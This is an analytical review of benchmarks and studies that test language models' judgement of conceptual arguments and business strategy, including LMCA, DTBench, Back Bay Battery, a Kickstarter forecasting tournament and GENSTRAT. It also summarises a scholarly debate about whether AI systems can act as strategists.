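Researchers can ask experts to judge a particular objection to a plan or conclusion, rather than the plan or conclusion itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, did this for what they call conceptual questions, which nobody can settle by observation or proof but on which people can make progress by arguing. Their examples come mostly from philosophy, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI. Business strategy is not among the listed topics, but a board arguing about whether to enter a new market faces a similar difficulty.

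The dataset contained short texts defending a position and 951 critiques of them. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including whether it addressed a central part of the position, how successfully it did so, and whether its claims were correct. They also gave each critique an overall score.

One position is an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This sounds clever but is wrong, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

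Three experts gave the bad critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and scored the good one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 and praised its precision. This was one of the model's largest mistakes in the dataset. Cooper and colleagues describe it as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a conclusion without much thought.

The researchers compared models by checking whether each one ranked critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. If the expert scored two critiques 0.9 and 0.3, a model that reversed them received a penalty of 0.6, the difference between the scores. A correct ranking received no penalty. The average penalty was 0.173 for random answers, 0.152 for a version of GPT-4 and 0.080 for GPT-5. GPT-4 was only slightly better than chance at telling good critiques from bad ones, while GPT-5's penalty was less than half that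 of random answers.

Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers, and that the skill does not carry over well to philosophy.

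*Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) found a similar pattern in a more adversarial setting. Models and human annotators judged how much each answer helped or harmed the witness's side in cross-examinations from real American trials, including O.J. Simpson's. In one example, a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she falsified an incident report, and she replies that a colleague once "corrected" one. GPT-4o rated this evasive answer as harmful to her, although it helped her by implying a denial. Larger models generally agreed more with the annotators, but reasoning models often did worse, partly because they overcomplicated the exchange.

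More thinking does not guarantee better philosophical analysis. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models repeatedly looked for counterexamples to a definition and then repaired it. More rounds made the definitions longer but not necessarily better.

### Scores in 2026

The argument dataset, now called LMCA, has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. In August 2026 its creators, who work at the research organisation Redwood Research, combined it with two other tests. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives LMCA 60 per cent of the total weight and the other two tests 20 per cent each.

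One of these tests checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model should never give a higher probability to a rival both cutting prices and opening a factory than to the rival cutting prices. The test doesn't require an expert to judge which answers are right, but consistent answers can still all be wrong.

The other test, DTBench, covers decisions in which one agent's choice gives information about another's. The classic example is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, players who take only the closed box receive $900,000 on average, and those who take both receive $101,000. But the contents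 of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone. Philosophers disagree about which argument should decide the player's choice. Two companies that use the same model to set prices have a related problem, because each can expect the other to reason as it does.

According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and another 130 that ask what a model would recommend in disputed cases such as Newcomb's problem. Only the first group counts towards the score. Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of those questions right, while guessing would get 40 per cent.

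Models have further to go on questions that require judgement. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the combined index, with 73.6 out of 100 and a margin of error of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because experts' ratings of arguments are too noisy for any model to match exactly. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to approach the limit on LMCA in about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the index, so ratings from an independent panel would help confirm the ranking.

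### How much the experts agree

LMCA is unusually informative about how far experts agree, because several people independently rated some of the same critiques. The table compares the ratings of three experts and GPT-5 with Emery Cooper's first ratings. The figures are weighted averages of the differences between ratings, so lower figures mean closer agreement.

| Expert | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Expert's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
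|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three experts were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. In a separate exercise, four to six people rated up to 52 critiques and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. They had instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. After the discussion, their ratings differed from the group's average by 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5.

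Most of the large disagreements had arisen because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail, and only three remained large. In one case the raters agreed closely on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This is good evidence that people can judge an argument separately from its conclusion, which the accelerator's evaluators did not have to do.

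The raters may still agree partly because they share an outlook. They are a small group of researchers with similar interests, and Cooper alone rated 946 of the first 951 critiques. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

Hiding the source of a text does not fully solve the problem of style either. The raters could not see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when it was a language model. Model-written critiques in the dataset were disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising the researchers' style without following their arguments. The accelerator study may have had the same problem, since phrasing can reveal the writer even when the label is removed.

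Researchers could build a similar dataset for business by asking strategists who disagree as sharply as Csaszar and Felin to rate the same objections to the appliance maker's heat pump plan. If the strategists agreed on which objections were strong, their agreement would be hard to explain by a shared theory of strategy, so a model's agreement with them would be better evidence of sound judgement.

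## How strategy tasks differ from the benchmarks behind general claims

When developers announce a model, they report its scores on exams, coding tests and chat rankings, but rarely how well it judges business arguments. It is reasonable to expect a model with high scores to be a good strategist if those tests demand the same skills as strategy, or if models that do well on them have also done well on strategic tasks.

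### What the tests leave out

Allen and McDonald rate chess-like games, the evaluation of business ideas and their own simulation on most of their five features of strategic decisions. The table adds the tests that developers usually cite.

| Type of test | Complex, interdependent choices | High stakes | Partly irreversible commitments over time | Delayed, noisy feedback | Deep uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
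| Exams, such as GPQA | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Coding tests, such as LiveCodeBench | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Chat rankings, such as LM Arena | No | No | No | Noisy but immediate | No |
| Games, such as chess and poker | Yes | No | Yes, within one game | Partly | No |
| Business simulations, such as Back Bay Battery | Yes | Only simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a first-time player |
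| Forecasting, such as the Kickstarter tournament | Partly | No | No | Yes, but too late to use | Partly |

An exam question usually contains the information a candidate needs, and somebody already knows the answer. Mari Sako of the University of Oxford, a contributor to the debate Chatterji and colleagues published, cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5 scored 97 per cent on the American medical licensing exam. She points out that professionals, unlike exam candidates, have to work out what the problem is. The appliance maker, for example, may believe it has to decide about heat pumps when its real problem is that its ovens cost too much to make.

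Coding has more in common with strategy, because a large program has many parts that depend on one another. But a computer can run the program within seconds, and the programmer can correct any mistakes and try again. Sako borrows a distinction from the economist Daron Acemoglu that explains why this matters. In an "easy-to-learn" task, an action has a simple link to a result that people can observe reliably. In a "hard-to-learn" task, the link is unknown or depends on the circumstances. Most coding tests are easy to learn in this sense, even when the problems are difficult. Opening a factory is hard to learn, because the same decision can succeed in one country and fail in another.

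On LM Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer before anyone has acted on it. Someone who asks for a plan to enter the heat pump market will therefore tend to vote for the plan that reads better. The consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 got higher marks for their write-ups even though they recommended the wrong course more often. A chat ranking could likewise favour a model that gives worse strategic advice.

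Games require players to plan ahead and deal with the consequences of their mistakes, but the rules define everything that can happen. Even in poker, where some cards are hidden, players know which cards are in the deck, so they can calculate the chance that an opponent holds a King. By contrast, nobody can list every subsidy that a future government might offer for heat pumps, let alone give each one a probability. Csaszar and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

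Allen and McDonald say that Back Bay Battery involves uncertainty, but the uncertainty is limited. The software is deterministic, so the same decisions always produce the same results. Players are uncertain only because they haven't seen the rules the designers wrote. That is enough to test how a newcomer copes with confusing evidence, but in a real market nobody has decided in advance whether the new technology will be profitable.

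Forecasting contests involve real uncertainty, but forecasters commit no resources and never have to recover from a bad choice. Kickstarter forecasters also had to predict only what the public would do, whereas a company considering an acquisition has to judge how well its own managers will merge the two businesses.

However, a test can predict performance on a task it does not resemble. For example, employers use exam grades to choose people for jobs that involve no exams.

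### Back Bay Battery and the newest models

Three of the studies compared models' strategic results with their scores on general benchmarks, and their findings differed. Allen and McDonald found that models with higher GPQA scores tended to manage the battery company better from GPT-3.5 up to o4-mini, but the relationship was negative from o3-mini to GPT-5. The relationship with LM Arena ratings similarly flattened or reversed. Allen and McDonald conclude that progress in reasoning and conversation once predicted better strategic performance but no longer does so reliably.

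The evidence is stronger for the early rise than for the later fall. Allen and McDonald plot both relationships without giving coefficients, and their two groups of models overlap. The falling group starts with o3-mini, from January 2025, while the rising group ends with o4-mini, from April 2025. Because o3-mini had the best score, a trend that starts with it is likely to slope downwards whatever the cause.

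The fall also disappeared when the prompt stressed the new technology, so the newer models had evidently not lost a general ability to run the company. They did worse than older models when they had to decide what to aim for, which is a large part of a manager's job.

### The venture tournament and Humanity's Last Exam

Csaszar and colleagues compared their 19 models' forecasting accuracy with the models' scores on three general benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers broad academic knowledge, LiveCodeBench covers programming, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions that require multi-step reasoning. They measured forecasting accuracy by rank correlation, which averaged 0.512.

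They then used regression, which finds the straight-line formula that best predicts one quantity from others. A coefficient of 0.084 means that a model one standard deviation above average on the benchmark had an accuracy about 0.084 higher, at roughly 0.60. The standard errors in brackets show how uncertain each estimate is.

| Benchmark | Coefficient when used alone | Variation in accuracy it explains alone | Coefficient when all three are used |
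|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.029 (0.035) | 4% | −0.037 (0.062) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.084 (0.029) | 32% | 0.154 (0.052) |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.045 (0.034) | 9% | −0.051 (0.078) |

Together, the three benchmarks explained 44 per cent of the variation, but only Humanity's Last Exam was statistically significant. Csaszar and colleagues call the exercise exploratory, but suggest that venture forecasting depends more on connecting ideas across fields than on recalling facts or following procedures.

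That is a lot to conclude from 19 models and three closely related benchmarks. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so the regression can estimate the separate effect of coding skill only from the few models that are unusually good or bad at coding for their exam scores. The standard errors imply that the other two tests account for more than 85 per cent of the variation in LiveCodeBench scores. This overlap is why the standard error for coding more than doubles when the regression includes all three tests.

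Both negative estimates are well within the margin of error, so they don't show that knowledge or coding skill makes a model a worse forecaster. They also help explain why the coefficient for Humanity's Last Exam nearly doubles. A model that does well on that test usually does well on the other two, so a larger positive coefficient is needed to offset the two negative ones. The 0.084 figure is the better guide to how much more accurate a higher-scoring model is likely to be.

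Adding benchmarks to a regression never lowers the share of variation it explains. If MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench had no explanatory value, adding them would still raise that share by as much as it rose here, from 32 to 44 per cent, about a quarter of the time.

The data also do not show that Humanity's Last Exam predicts accuracy better than the coding test does. The exam's correlation with accuracy was about 0.57, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.81, which includes the coding test's correlation of about 0.30. The uncertainty is greater than that interval indicates, because the 19 models come from only seven families. Five are versions of GPT-5, and most of those ranked the projects almost identically.

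Still, a correlation of 0.57 is respectable for such a noisy outcome. The models' tournament rankings correlated at only 0.54 with their rankings on the second sample of projects. If that figure shows how repeatable the results are, a perfect measure of lasting forecasting ability would correlate at only about 0.73 (the square root of 0.54) with the results from one sample.

### GENSTRAT and partial correlation

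Shadarevian and colleagues used a partial correlation to check whether their ranking of models at betting games measured anything beyond general ability. The ranking predicted how well ten models did at six new games, but general ability alone might explain why a model did well at both the original games and the new ones.

A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after allowing for a third. Taller children tend to know more words, mainly because they are older. Suppose that height and vocabulary have a correlation of 0.64, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with age. If x is height, y is vocabulary and z is age, the partial correlation is

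(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

The top line is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 0. Among children of the same age, height would tell nothing about vocabulary.

Models' strength in the original betting games had a correlation of 0.95 with their strength in the six new ones. The partial correlation, controlling for their LM Arena ratings, was still 0.90. If LM Arena ratings were equally correlated with both sets of games, that correlation was about 0.71. On that assumption, chat ratings were a fair guide to how well a model played, but results in the original games gave a good deal of extra information about its strength in the new ones.

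With only ten models, the 95 per cent interval for the partial correlation runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LM Arena votes reflect the style and helpfulness of chat answers as well as reasoning, so controlling for them probably leaves much of a model's general reasoning ability unaccounted for. Controlling for GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam could give a much lower partial correlation. The new games also ran on the same software as the old ones, so skill at understanding that software's rulebooks could help a model in both.

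The pattern of wins gives some idea of which skills carried over. The gap between the top models and the weakest was 1.89 chips per game larger in the third of games where the best action depends most on later events than in the third where it depends least. The gap shrank in games where the best action depends heavily on who the opponent is. This fits the evidence from the models' written reasoning, which linked winning to planning, a skill that maths and coding problems also require, but not to thinking about the opponent.

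### Which explanations fit all three?

A model that does well on one strategic task can do poorly on another, which is one obstacle to a simple answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the venture tournament, which tested predictions of fundraising, but did worse than the average MBA student at Back Bay Battery, which involved running a battery company. It came seventh of twelve in GENSTRAT, where most of its opponents were newer. GPT-5 was also near the top in the venture tournament and below the students at Back Bay Battery. No general benchmark could predict both results well for the same model.

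The other two studies cast doubt on Allen and McDonald's suggestion that tuning for other fields has made recent models worse at handling uncertainty. Kickstarter forecasts involve plenty of uncertainty, and models with higher scores on the hardest exam did better at them. GENSTRAT's games involve hidden information, and models from 2026 took the top six places. The explanation could still hold for decisions that stretch over many years, which neither study tested.

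The three results fit better with the idea that general ability helps most when a task spells out what to do. GENSTRAT gave models the rules, the goal and a list of legal moves, and the newest models led. The Kickstarter tournament posed a clear question but gave no rules for answering it, and performance was moderately linked to exam scores. Back Bay Battery's standard prompt gave no goal, and the link did not hold among the newest models. Stating a goal made newer models score higher than older ones, which also supports the idea. However, GPT-5 gained only slightly from the clearer instruction, so something else must have held it back too.

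Chance and measurement error could also explain much of the disagreement. When a study includes models as far apart in ability as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, almost any two tests will rank them similarly. The differences among leading models are smaller, so chance affects their order more. In GENSTRAT, the margins of error of the top six models overlap even with more than 40,000 matches.

Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same current models all three tasks, each with and without a stated goal. If clear instructions explain the earlier differences, exam scores should predict results better in the versions that state a goal. If the differences were mostly luck, they should shrink as researchers add models and repeat the runs.

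### A model trained in 1633

Even if performance on strategy tasks were closely linked to performance on general benchmarks, we still wouldn't know whether models can do parts of strategy that none of these tests include. Scholars from several fields debated this at a University of Utah conference in August 2025, and *Strategy Science* published their essays in March 2026 as a debate by Chatterji and colleagues.

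Teppo Felin argues against AI strategists on the grounds that data about the past cannot supply new causal theories. He and Matthias Holweg ask readers to imagine a language model trained on all the scientific text available in 1633, when Galileo was tried for defending the view that the Earth moves round the Sun. Felin says the model would describe this view as delusional and wrong, because most of its training text did. He argues that a model trained on business history likewise cannot recognise a strategy whose value depends on most people being mistaken.

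The thought experiment assumes part of what it is meant to prove. A complete scientific library in 1633 would have included Copernicus, Kepler and the book for which Galileo was on trial. The model's training data would therefore have contained the case for both sides, and we don't know whether its output would have followed the majority. Most scholars at the time rejected Galileo's view, so a model that did the same would have been no worse than the average expert. Felin could reply that average experts do not create breakthroughs and that strategy is about the exceptions.

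Researchers at the University of Zurich have built something close to the imagined model. They trained their "time-locked" models, called Ranke-4B, only on books and newspapers published before a chosen date, from 1913 to 1946 depending on the model. Felin treats them as a test of his argument and concludes that they repeat the dominant beliefs of their time, but his essay gives no scored results. Judging by their name, the models also have only about four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is very small by current standards, and could explain any failure to produce new theories.

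A fairer test would use real disputes that were still open at the model's cutoff. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. Researchers could give Wegener's evidence and his critics' replies to a model with a 1946 cutoff, then compare its verdict with those of geologists at the time. They would need many such disputes, including ones in which the majority was right, because otherwise a model that always sided with the minority would pass. If time-locked models picked the side later shown to be right more often than the experts of their day did, that would be strong evidence against Felin's argument.

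### Averages, exceptions and search

Felin's evidence from business comes mainly from two studies of start-ups. Bonelli (2025) found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools shifted towards companies resembling past successes. They got better at predicting ordinary outcomes but were less likely to back the unusual ventures that became rare, major successes. The tools were mostly statistical and built on past deals, so a language model that can read a founder's argument might behave differently. Gius (2025) found that disagreement among the judges of start-up competitions predicted success. If so, averaging the judges' scores discards useful information.

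Felin also objects that models learn what works on average, while a strategist has to decide for one company. Most appliance makers that start selling heat pumps might lose money, but one with thousands of loyal installers could still do well. A model can take the installers into account if someone mentions them, but Felin argues that no large set of past cases shows how much they matter in this company's position.

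Models in the Kickstarter tournament made useful predictions about projects that did not exist when their training ended. His claim that a language model "can say nothing useful about the future" beyond summarising how its training text describes it therefore already looks too strong. But the tournament provides little evidence against his narrower claim that models cannot originate causal theories.

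Felipe Csaszar replies to Felin that people, too, learn only from the past. He expects useful novelty to come from systems that generate and compare huge numbers of plans, with language models as components. One model might propose a plan, another criticise it, and others simulate competitors and customers. Chess programs similarly combine a rough judgement of each position with a search through an enormous number of moves.

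Felin doubts that search is enough, because almost all combinations of ideas are useless and a search needs a way to select the ones worth considering. There are more than eight trillion ways to choose five elements from a list of a thousand. He thinks only a theory of how value arises can narrow down the combinations.

Whether search can replace a theory depends heavily on how accurately the system scores the plans it generates. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.5 with the plans' true value, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the top-scoring plan out of 1,000 will score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but its true value will be only about 1.6 above. Searching a million plans raises the true figure to about 2.4. Search therefore helps even when the scoring is poor, but the winning plan will usually be worse than it appeared. If the system also consistently overrates fashionable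 ideas, a larger search will find plans that are more fashionable rather than better.

### Making strategy verifiable

Csaszar thinks the main obstacle is that models get so little feedback on strategy. Chess programs can be trained on wins and losses, but models get no comparable signal about whether a plan for a company was good. He wants researchers to make strategy verifiable, meaning that they can check whether an answer is right.

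Some strategic questions have answers that can be checked against later events. Csaszar and colleagues recount that in 1943 Alan Turing said he wanted to build a machine no cleverer than a mediocre company president. It would take in facts about commodity prices and stocks and say whether to buy or sell, and its answer could be checked against later prices. Csaszar suggests similar tests in which models predict how share prices will react to company announcements or how new products will sell. He also suggests having experts rate models' plans, and testing models for qualities that a board would look for in a chief executive, such as attitude to risk and causal reasoning.

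Only the prediction tests check answers against what later happened, and training a model on those outcomes could still improve the wrong skill. If a company trained a model on share-price reactions, for example, the model might learn to write announcements investors like rather than to choose good strategies.

The data would also be scarce. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, while a company that buys five businesses a year has only 50 results to learn from after a decade, and each depends partly on luck.

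Csaszar's view would be weaker if models learned to score highly on tests of strategy but did no better on other kinds of decisions, because they would have learned little from verifiable outcomes beyond how to do well on the tests. It would also be weaker if models became good strategists without training on verifiable outcomes. There are already signs of this. The models in the Kickstarter tournament and GENSTRAT did well, and there is no indication that their developers trained them for either task. Csaszar could answer that they would have done even better with feedback on strategy.

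He also predicts that groups of models that debate and filter options will outperform a single prompt. The tournament did not test this, because its models only pooled their rankings.

### Strategy as work shared between people and machines

Several contributors to the debate think Felin and Csaszar pay too little attention to how organisations make decisions. Sako argues that strategy begins when someone defines the problem, and that faster search is no use if it answers the wrong question. The standard version of Back Bay Battery gives her some support, since the newest models did badly when nobody told them what to aim for. Researchers could test her view by giving a model a company's records and asking only what its managers should worry about. If the model regularly identified important problems before the managers did, it would be hard to argue that only people can define them.

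Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, gives another reason for keeping people involved. Companies revise their goals as they learn, so somebody has to check that a plan still serves those goals. She cites research in which models found a detail buried in a long document but failed to notice when something was missing, and could define a concept correctly but not apply it. Much of this research predates the models of 2026. Her case would weaken if newer systems became reliable at noticing gaps, or if human checks made results worse, which the Kickstarter tournament did not test.

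Karim Lakhani of Harvard is more optimistic about combining people and models. He argues that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of work in aviation. In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, he and his colleagues found that individuals with AI did as well as two-person teams without it. Allen and McDonald report that 776 professionals took part and that AI raised the quality of their solutions by 0.37 standard deviations. The task was product innovation and experts rated the solutions, so the result may not apply to decisions about whole markets.

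Lakhani proposes open competitions in which people without AI, people with AI, and AI systems alone tackle the same strategic problems. He takes the idea from Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. If AI systems alone kept doing as well as people with AI, the results would count against Lakhani's own position, because human involvement would need a justification other than better decisions.

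James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thinks good strategy comes from disagreement. He says successful leadership teams argue about substance, while a chatbot usually gives one polished answer without showing its uncertainty. In his group's experiments, people who received a single credible recommendation felt confident but were bad at telling true new information from false. They did better when the AI openly took a side for or against their initial view, although their confidence fell. When they watched AIs with opposing views argue, their accuracy improved and their confidence matched it more closely.

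These experiments tested whether individuals could judge facts, which is quite different from a board choosing a strategy. If Evans is right, a board that sees several AI systems disagree will make better decisions than one that sees a single recommendation. If the two boards did equally well, the case for showing the disagreement would be weak. The models would also have to produce real disagreement, unlike the simulated officials in the Taiwan war game, who hardly ever argued. Evans reports that newer reasoning models develop something like an internal debate, with more conflict on harder problems.

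Aaron Chatterji of Duke University, who was also OpenAI's chief economist when the essays appeared, expects AI to take over parts of a strategist's work but not the whole job. A strategist has to check a report, adapt it to the company, persuade colleagues and answer for the result. He distinguishes what AI can do from what people will let it do, and expects organisations to want an accountable human. This prediction is about what people will accept, so higher benchmark scores could not refute it. It would be proved false if boards began to leave major decisions to AI systems without making any executive answerable for them, and shareholders and courts did not object.
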